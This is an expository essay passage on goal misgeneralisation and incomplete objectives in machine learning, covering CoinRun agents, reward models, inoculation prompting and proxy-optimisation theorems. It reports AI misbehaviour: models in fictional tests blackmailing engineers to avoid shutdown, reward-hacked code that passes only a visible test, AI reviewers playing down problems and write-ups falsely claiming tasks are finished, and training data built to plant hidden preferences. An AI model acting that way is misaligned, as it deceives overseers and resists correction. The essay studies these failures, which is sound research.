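Builders who don't know what the shortcut is may still be able to collect unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the model. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such pictures to find several rules that fit the training data, then obtains a few labels to choose between them.

The first stage trains one network with two or more outputs, each of which is a complete classifier. The outputs share all the earlier layers. Training minimises

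$$\sum_i L_S(h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(h_i,h_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(h_i)$$

The first term makes every output fit the labelled training pictures. The other two use only the unlabelled pictures. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one output's answers reveal about another's. *R* is an optional term that keeps each output from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label.

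Suppose the training pictures show wolves on snow and huskies on grass, and the unlabelled pictures contain both animals, with and without snow, in equal numbers. If both outputs depend on snow, their mutual information is 1 bit, because each answer determines the other. It is still 1 bit if the second output always gives the opposite answer on the unlabelled pictures. Two opposite outputs can therefore depend on the same feature, which is why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. If one output depends on snow and the other on the animal, their mutual information is zero. Training therefore favours this pair, which also fits all the training labels.

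In the second stage, the program ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the outputs disagree about them, and a person labels the top-ranked ones, which here are huskies on snow and wolves without it. One correct label is enough to choose between a perfect snow rule and a perfect animal rule, but if the rules are imperfect, a few more labels make the choice more reliable.

The method needs some unlabelled pictures on which the two rules disagree. In the earlier mixed collection, with 60 per cent of wolves and 50 per cent of huskies on snow, the mutual information between snow and animal is only about 0.007 bits, so the method could work well. If the pictures came from the original source, the two rules would agree on every picture, so training could not separate the rules and the builders would have no useful picture to label.

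Lee and colleagues also tested their method on Waterbirds with the rare groups removed from training, using the original validation pictures as the unlabelled set.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two separately trained networks | 34.8% |
| Group-robust training | 47.1% |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | 82.4% |

These figures are comparable only with one another, because the details of training evidently affect the score a great deal. Ordinary training scored 7.0 per cent here, 33.4 per cent in Roder and Schweighofer's version and 38.4 per cent in Kirichenko and colleagues'.

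The method also did better with 4 labelled pictures from the new conditions than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other retrained the last layer on them. Neither alternative used the unlabelled pictures, so the comparison reflects the benefit of those pictures as well as of the method.

The method did less well on the celebrity faces with some exceptions left in, where it reached 55.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group. A rival method that trains twice, giving more weight the second time to pictures the first model got wrong, reached 81.1 per cent. But it needed group labels to choose its settings, and fell to 40.6 per cent when the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead.

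Lee and colleagues also tested their method on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients were already being treated with a chest drain, so a classifier could use the drain as a shortcut instead of detecting the collapsed lung. For patients without a drain, the AUC rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which a model's builders could do only if they already knew about the shortcut.

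The number of outputs matters too. In a test on pictures made of four tiles, each of which indicated the label on its own, a model with four outputs easily learned to use the handwritten digits. But none of its outputs did much better than guessing on the tile with cars and trucks (the best was 53.4 per cent accurate, when 68.7 was achievable). Builders who don't know how many shortcuts their data contain can't be sure that any of the outputs performs the intended task.

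### Why the choice needs outside information

Training many different models and keeping the one with the best held-out score may not replace the extra labels. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, this method can't identify the model that will do best in other conditions.

Two models can have the same loss on the training source but give different answers for a husky on snow, one "husky" and the other "wolf". Which model is better in the new conditions depends on which answer is right. The training source contains no such picture, so the models' scores on it are the same in either case. Any procedure that uses only those scores must therefore choose the same model in both cases, and in one of them that choice is wrong.

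A higher test score can still go with better results elsewhere, but builders who rely on this link are assuming something about the new conditions. They could instead use examples from several environments, or knowledge such as "the label refers to the animal's shape". That knowledge depends on the task. Teney and colleagues point out that it may be right to prioritise colour over shape for traffic signs.

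They tested the selection problem by training classifiers to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. They kept the features of an existing network fixed and trained 12 classifiers on them, requiring each to rely on different features. The best one correctly classified 82.5 per cent of samples from hospitals that had supplied no training data, compared with 68.4 per cent for ordinary training. But the researchers picked it using the correct labels from those hospitals. Scores on the training hospitals did not predict which classifier would be best at new ones, and the best classifier for one set of new hospitals was usually not the best for another.

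Teney and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the labelled samples from the new hospitals, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on them correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole set. A builder who can get that many labels from the place of use can choose well among the available models without knowing what shortcut the rejected models rely on.

However, the new labels have to record the right answers for the intended task. A health system choosing between risk algorithms would need doctors' assessments of the new patients rather than the cost of their care.

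## Does the same gap appear in systems trained on rewards and instructions?

Systems that learn from rewards, or from written examples of good answers, can have the same fault as the snow detector. They can do as well as possible in training without learning the intended task, and the fault shows only when conditions change.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment such as a video game. Nobody tells it the right action. It receives a number, the reward, after each step, and training adjusts its policy π, the rule that chooses an action in each situation, to make the expected total as large as possible:

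$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr]$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.999, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps counts as about 9. The reward does the job of a classifier's labels and loss, and the situations in which the agent practises do the job of the training photographs, so both the reward and the situations can leave out something the builders care about.

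### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

In reward misspecification, the agent is rewarded for something other than the intended behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by how well the agent scores on its reward while it misbehaves. It scores well if the reward was misspecified and badly if the goal misgeneralised.

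The snow detector resembles goal misgeneralisation, because its labels were right but it scores badly on new pictures that break the pattern. The algorithm that predicted health care costs is closer to reward misspecification, because costs were the wrong thing to predict.

An agent resembles the snow detector only in part. A classifier gives one answer and pursues no goal, while an agent takes hundreds of actions and can skilfully overcome obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, which left it worse off than an agent moving at random, which would usually have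 scored about zero.

An agent can have a goal in this sense without wanting anything. Shah and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whatever happens inside the network. To blame a failure on a wrong goal, they also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new conditions, perhaps after a little extra tuning. The snow detector might not meet this requirement, since Inception's early-layer features may be too crude to tell a husky's face from a wolf's. If so, the detector couldn't have told the animals apart, and it would be misleading to blame its failure on a wrong goal.

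An agent's environment can also change through its own actions alone. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

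### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

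The coin was in the same position in all 100,000 levels, though they otherwise varied a great deal, so "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in each. More levels of the same kind could not have separated the two goals, just as more photographs of wolves on snow could not have revealed the snow rule.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. A similar experiment with a mouse in a maze needed much more variation. The cheese was always in the top right corner at first, and the researchers then let its position vary within a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Cheese near the corner but not in it does little to contradict the rule "go to the corner".

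The exact goal the CoinRun agents had learned is harder to identify. Training uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall that ends each level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To see whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. So the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall and the actor had learned to go right, but neither had learned that the coin was the goal.

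### Repairing the CoinRun agent

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to repair the *CoinRun* agent without any reward information from the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, resembles Diversify and Disambiguate, which finds several rules that fit the training data and then chooses between them. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded images of them. A program compared these images with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person then looked at two pictures, one typical of each candidate, and chose the one with the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward.

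The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. A program that only ever goes right gets the coin in more than half the levels because the coin is often in its path. Ordinary training added less than four points, which may just reflect better dodging of monsters and lava. Concept extrapolation with a human choice added 16 points.

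Armstrong and colleagues subtitle their paper "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", which is too strong. Their best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, and they don't report how often an agent with the true reward would have succeeded on the same levels. That result also depended on a person saying which candidate was correct, although they write that the method uses no new reward information. The person's answer is only one bit of information, but the training levels didn't provide it. The agent that pursued both candidates didn't need that answer, and it gained about ten points over the program that always moves right. Both agents also needed images from levels where the coin had moved.

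The earlier agents had little evidence against always going right when 2 per cent of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. If an agent that only goes right gets about 55 per cent of such coins, it misses the coin in only about 0.9 per cent of all training levels. Waterbirds has a larger share of exceptions, and ordinary training still does badly on its worst group. A coin may be easier to learn than a bird because it always looks the same.

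### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train large models in several stages, each with its own objective, so the last reward may not be a good guide to what a system has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them a second time, usually with a different object. Finally, they tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

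The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although their training had not specified what to do with two. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, using the rating system for chess players, and the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7 per cent of held-out pairs. Shape mattered more than colour. After training on a second object, agents still favoured features of their first, even when the second did not share them.

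The researchers explain these results with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. In the following illustration, every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the fixed level is 4.

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
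| After further training on a red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second stage, the red diamond is already worth 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to each of its features. At the end, the red cross is worth 5 and the red diamond 4, and the agent would choose the cross about 73 per cent of the time, even though it last trained on the diamond. Brown and Young observed both effects behind this result. A feature that appeared in both stages gained value, and it reduced how much value the new feature beside it gained.

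The model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, but it predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives the researchers tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent had a single random seed, and all of them used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. The study therefore shows that early goals can persist, but not how strongly they persist in a large language model.

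### When the reward is itself a model

A programmer can easily check whether an agent has reached a coin, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers of language models therefore often train a reward model. People compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give a score *r* to each answer so that

$$P(\text{answer 2 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_2 - r_1)}}$$

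If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

A reward model learns from labelled examples, as the snow detector did, so it can be underspecified in the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that the source text supports. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each of the five into a reward model five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

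The 25 models were nearly equally accurate on held-out examples. At the largest size, they judged an average of 71.4 per cent of the Reddit comparisons correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2 per cent of the assistant comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6. But when two models built on different copies each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks.

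Some of that disagreement is harmless, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. The scores are better evidence. Each model naturally gave the answers it scored highest a higher score than other models did. Models built on the same copy as that model also scored those answers higher than models built on a different copy did, so part of each score came from accidents of the original training. When a language model was trained on one model's scores, the models disagreed more as training went on, because the language model's answers became less like those that people had compared.

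### What averaging several reward models can fix

One remedy is to combine five reward models, for example by averaging their scores, so that a mistake by one counts for less. Eisenstein and colleagues used this method to choose the best of many Reddit summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with unselected ones from the same language model. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model had made the choice, 87.3 per cent when the choice came from five models built on the same copy, and 90 per cent when it came from five built on different copies.

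The judge had learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller models, so it could share their faults. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons also favoured the combined scores, but it detected more cases in which further training on the rewards made the answers worse.

Averaging did not help with mistakes that all five models made. Only about 8 per cent of the assistant answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. But after training on the combined score, about half of the language model's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. On the third task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be false.

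D'Amour and colleagues' image networks likewise shared most of their drop in accuracy. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. One kind of fault can also turn into another. When a reward model learns a shortcut from reasonable human judgements, a language model trained on its scores has a misspecified reward.

### Fine-tuning data that fit two lessons

Developers also teach language models directly from examples by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on a smaller set of questions and good answers. The examples can often fit more than one lesson. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on short mathematics questions with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Because every answer had both features, a developer who wanted only the capitals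 could not have shown that with these examples. The model learned both habits and applied them to questions unrelated to mathematics.

The remedy was to add the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and leave it out when using the model. The resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. A model trained with an instruction about capitals instead answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

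Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish more predictable, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. Training raises the word's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which the instruction cuts from 0.99 to 0.1. Shortcuts persist in image networks for a similar reason, because little error remains to correct them. In inoculation prompting, the builders use this effect to keep the model from learning unwanted behaviour.

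A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), published the same idea under the same name in *Inoculation Prompting*, and one of their tests closely resembles the snow detector. They fine-tuned a language model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model relied on the mention of ambiance and did badly on the test. When the team instructed the model during training to rate reviews that mentioned ambiance higher, the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about a different subject, such as shoe size, did much worse.

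The method also worked on computer code. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model entirely on cheating solutions, which passed the one visible test by returning its expected answer and failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before fine-tuning. It presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these examples.

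Inoculation prompting supplies the missing information as a sentence instead of new data. Someone still has to know roughly what the unwanted lesson is, and the model has to understand the description. The wording can also matter. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Tan and colleagues also found that some instructions could still bring out the unwanted behaviour after training.

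Concept ablation fine-tuning, another approach from 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the network's activations during training. Like P-ClArC, the repair for image classifiers, it requires someone to recognise which direction in the activations represents that concept.

### Lessons that nobody can see

In some cases people can't find the unwanted lesson by reading the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, made training sets intended to give a model a particular preference, then had people and language models remove everything that seemed related to it. After fine-tuning on one of these sets, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4 per cent of the time, up from 9.4 per cent. A set intended to create a preference for pandas raised the share of answers naming them from 13.4 to 30 per cent. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything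 suspicious in the data.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict such changes before training. They averaged the activations that the data produced in the original model and added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The prediction for pandas was close, at 25.8 per cent, while the one for Reagan was in the right direction but far too low, at 22 per cent. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83 per cent, but fine-tuning lowered the figure to 3.4 per cent. The researchers report the best result over a range of strengths for the added average, and a builder who had not yet trained the model might not know which strength to choose. The method may be useful as a warning, but it does not yet replace testing the trained model.

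### Good answers or good reasons?

Training a model to behave well has the same ambiguity. A set of examples in which an AI declines to blackmail an engineer fits both the lesson "don't harm people" and the lesson "don't blackmail anyone in stories like these". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier tests had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

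When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas carried over better, although it looks much less like the test. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3 per cent. The reasoning rules out some of the lessons a model could draw from the answers alone. For example, an answer that explains why blackmail would wrong the engineer is hard to interpret as a rule that applies only to one kind of story.

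OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from an attempt to shape a model's behaviour by training it on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems before the final stages of training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

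These findings are compatible. The experiments used different models and documents, and an approach can beat direct training on test cases while leaving much of a model's behaviour unchanged. But a good score on the test that inspired the training is poor evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

### Are the examples too simple to matter?

Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralise to some degree but doubts that this supports the most serious warnings about AI. Those warnings often rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad argues that a catastrophe requires much more, namely agents that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to reach their goals. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a goal that was wrong but not dangerous.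 In his view, no known example of goal misgeneralisation is nearly severe enough, and many involve very simple systems.

Thorstad also expects the problem to shrink as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of material. One of his examples is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, the model replied that this would be inefficient.

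The point about severity is sound, because running past a coin or writing too many lists is far less serious than seizing power, and the experiments were not designed to show how severe such faults could become. The point about training on a wider range of material also has support, since adding a few randomly placed coins to training helped a great deal.

The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can describe the right strategy when asked, but not that it would follow that strategy in a long task. Shah and colleagues give a small example of the difference. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing a sum. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Gopher could do the arithmetic, so its failure was not a lack of ability.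 It dates from 2021, and current models would be unlikely to make that mistake.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes problems with more recent systems in everyday use. Its author, who often has AI systems review other AI systems' work, reports write-ups that convince reviewers a task is finished when it is not. The author tentatively attributes some of the lenient reviewing to a learned habit of playing down problems. This is one user's experience, and the cause could equally be a misspecified reward, if people or reward models rated confident reports highly. Still, it suggests that the gap also occurs outside toy mazes.

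In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", the second-highest grade in favour of a property, and gave none of the eight properties the highest grade.

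That rating rests on a single study, which found that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The reviewers thought this might be random or inconsistent behaviour instead of a wrong goal. Tan and colleagues later added one of several instructions during the same kind of fine-tuning. An instruction that described the model as malicious greatly reduced the harmful answers, and so did one that said its code often had subtle errors. A third instruction, worded much like the second but without the errors, had no such effect. This dependence on the instruction's content is hard to explain if the harmful answers were only noise, but it doesn't show that the model was pursuing a goal.

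The low grade also reflects which studies the review covered. Uuk and colleagues searched for influential work on general-purpose AI published up to August 2025 and mostly left out narrow studies, so the CoinRun and maze experiments were not among the 19 studies. They stress that "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and that the systems in these studies are already out of date.

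The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger against confident predictions of catastrophe than against the narrower claim that training on a reward or a set of good answers can leave the intended behaviour undetermined. The CoinRun agents, the 25 reward models and the restaurant reviews all support that claim, and in each case researchers could measure the gap between intended and learned behaviour because they knew the intended task. With a language model that answers millions of questions, nobody can list every rule that would fit the training data, so these experiments can't show how often the model has learned the wrong one.

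## What follows for the way objectives are specified?

If a reward or a set of examples leaves the intended behaviour undetermined, builders can write a more complete objective, but for most real tasks nobody can write a fully complete one, as Doshi-Velez and Kim argued. Builders therefore need to know when an omission does harm, and what they can do about it besides adding to the objective.

### When leaving something out does harm

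*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the first question with a mathematical model. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a state *s* gives each attribute a value. The person's true utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if it fits a budget, written *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute uses more of that budget. Each attribute *k* also has a lowest possible value *b<sub>k</sub>*.

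A system then changes the world to maximise a proxy, which rises with each of the *J* attributes it includes and ignores the rest, where *J* is less than *L*. The first theorem says that if the system settles at a state *s*\* where the proxy is as high as it can go, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value:

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k$$

To prove it, suppose the system has settled and some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly frees part of the budget and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it. The system can use the freed budget to increase an included attribute, which raises the proxy. So the proxy was not at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the system had settled.

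### A website that recommends content

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four values. The squares of the values can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

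Suppose no value can fall below zero and the website starts at (2, 2, 6, 7). The table shows one path the system could take.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 7 | 4 | 17 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. The system passes through the best possible state, with all four values at 5, but continues because the proxy can still rise. True utility falls below its starting value only when the proxy passes about 13.8, which is 97 per cent of its maximum. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and takes 2 from the omitted attributes. Designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

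### How bad can it get?

In this example the loss is limited, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It starts from a condition on the states that fit the budget and have a true utility of at least *u*. For every *u*, these states must form a compact set, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or worth less than *u*. (This condition ignores the lowest values *b<sub>k</sub>*.)

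If the condition holds, maximising any partial objective eventually brings true utility down to *u* or less, however low *u* is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the system could maximise at least one partial objective without doing this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the condition to hold when an attribute becomes less valuable, or takes more resources to raise, as it increases.

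*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophy paper about the same model, illustrates the effect with an example. The total value of happiness *x* and beauty *y* is *x* + *y*, and the budget is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. A system that starts at (3, 3) and maximises only happiness lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the system would give up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, and the total would be about −5.7.

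These results depend on the attributes sharing a budget, and on the system being able to lower the omitted ones and pushing the proxy as far as it will go. A partial objective can be harmless or even helpful when circumstances differ:

- The starting point is poor. If the website started at (2, 2, 2, 2), maximising revenue and engagement would raise true utility from 8 to 14.1.
- Something stops the omitted attributes from falling far. If diversity and well-being could not go below 2, the website would end at 17.6, slightly above its original 17.
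- The included attribute is always worth what it costs. In another of Neth's examples, each unit of *y* uses the same budget as a unit of *x* but is worth twice as much, so maximising *y* alone gives the best result.
- The system can't affect the omitted attributes, or leaves them alone. If the website kept diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, it would end at 18.5.

The theorems also describe where the system ends up, not how long it takes to get there. They apply to systems that divide up resources, so they are of little use for understanding a classifier that only labels photographs.

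### What is wrong with a proxy?

Neth agrees with the common objection that a proxy distorts what people value, but points out that a proxy can still be useful when the real aim is too complicated to measure. A stronger objection would show that maximising the proxy makes things worse, but Neth thinks the compactness condition is the wrong way to show this.

The condition is too weak, because it holds in the example of happiness and beauty, where a system that starts from (2, 2) and maximises happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest possible value. A proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

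Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. The first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than when they started. To apply this condition, people only need to judge which states are better than others, without putting a number on utility.

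Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The recommendation website could lose all of either diversity or well-being and still raise true utility from 17 to 17.3, by raising the other three attributes to 5.77 each. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet maximising revenue and engagement still lowers true utility to 14.1. A weaker condition would be enough, namely that today's state is better than any state in which all the omitted attributes are at their minimum, because by the theorem the system ends up in such a state.

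### How people cope with incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. An employer can't write a contract that tells a worker what to do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these incomplete contracts with the rewards people write for AI systems. In their view, a gap between the reward and what people want is routine and mostly unavoidable, so designers should plan for it.

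Even a simple contract has gaps. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons for such gaps. People can't foresee everything, and working out and writing down more terms takes time and money. Some things that matter can't be proved in court, much as there are important goals that no known method can train a system to pursue. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

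Contracts still work, because much of what governs them isn't written in the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, being criticised or feeling guilty. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

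Adding a rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem in general. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody would care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those people. A general penalty for changing the surroundings has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building systems that predict whether a community would judge an action wrong and count predicted disapproval against the action.

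Some remedies from contract theory carry over more directly. One is to reward the measurable part of a job less strongly, so that it doesn't crowd out the rest. For example, a school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary, because paying them by test scores would encourage them to spend their time on test preparation. Likewise, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if it is also to make room for other drivers. On the path in the website table, an incentive too weak to push the proxy past 13.8 would have done no net harm.

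Another approach is to reward a system for the wider results of its work, as a firm's profits reward its owner. The reward for a program that tags photographs on a social network could also depend on the network's size, advertising revenue and bad publicity. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this probably hurt the company on all such measures. But these results arrive slowly and have many causes, and a company's success is only a proxy for the interests of the people it affects.

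Fines and lost reputations are harder to transfer to AI systems because they work on people who have something to lose, so the proposal relies on predicted disapproval. But that prediction would also have to be learned, and it could have the same fault as any other trained model. For instance, a system that learns from complaints would probably overlook harms that people seldom notice, such as patients going without care because their low costs made them look healthy.

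*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade et al., 2025) applies the comparison to language models. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, is incomplete because the meaning of both words depends on context. Suggesting a bar for the evening may be bad advice in a place that prohibits alcohol. Stanczak and colleagues see such gaps partly as an opportunity to involve more of the people affected in deciding what models should do. They deliberately leave the technical details to later research.

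### When the system's own figures look good

Renegotiation works only if somebody notices that the contract is failing. Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022), in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, simulated a film recommender that can fail while its own figures look excellent. There are 100 categories of film. In each round the system lists 20 films from different categories and treats a click as a sign that the user likes that film's category. When users click on what they like, the system learns well, and in one simulation its lists scored 14.95 out of a possible 15.

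Zobel and colleagues simulated a user who likes only one category and doesn't know its name. This user clicks on each film in turn until a good one appears, so most clicks lead to disappointment. If the category is number 90 and the system breaks ties by showing lower numbers first, it eventually fills its lists with lower-numbered categories and stops showing number 90, apart from increasingly rare random trials. The system estimates satisfaction at 20 out of 20, while the user's actual satisfaction approaches zero. A random list would include the right category one time in five.

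Comparing clicks on the two kinds of list would miss the fault because it would favour the worse system. Random lists would get fewer clicks, since the user stops clicking after finding a good film.

How badly the system fails depends on details of its design and of the user. If it broke ties at random, it would eventually rank the right category first. In another simulation, where the user liked four categories to varying degrees, the learner did better than random choice. Its score approached 0.88, while random lists would average about 0.59 on the same measure. Zobel and colleagues write that the learner again did worse than random choice, but their own numbers contradict this. The system still estimated its own score far too high, at 5.92.

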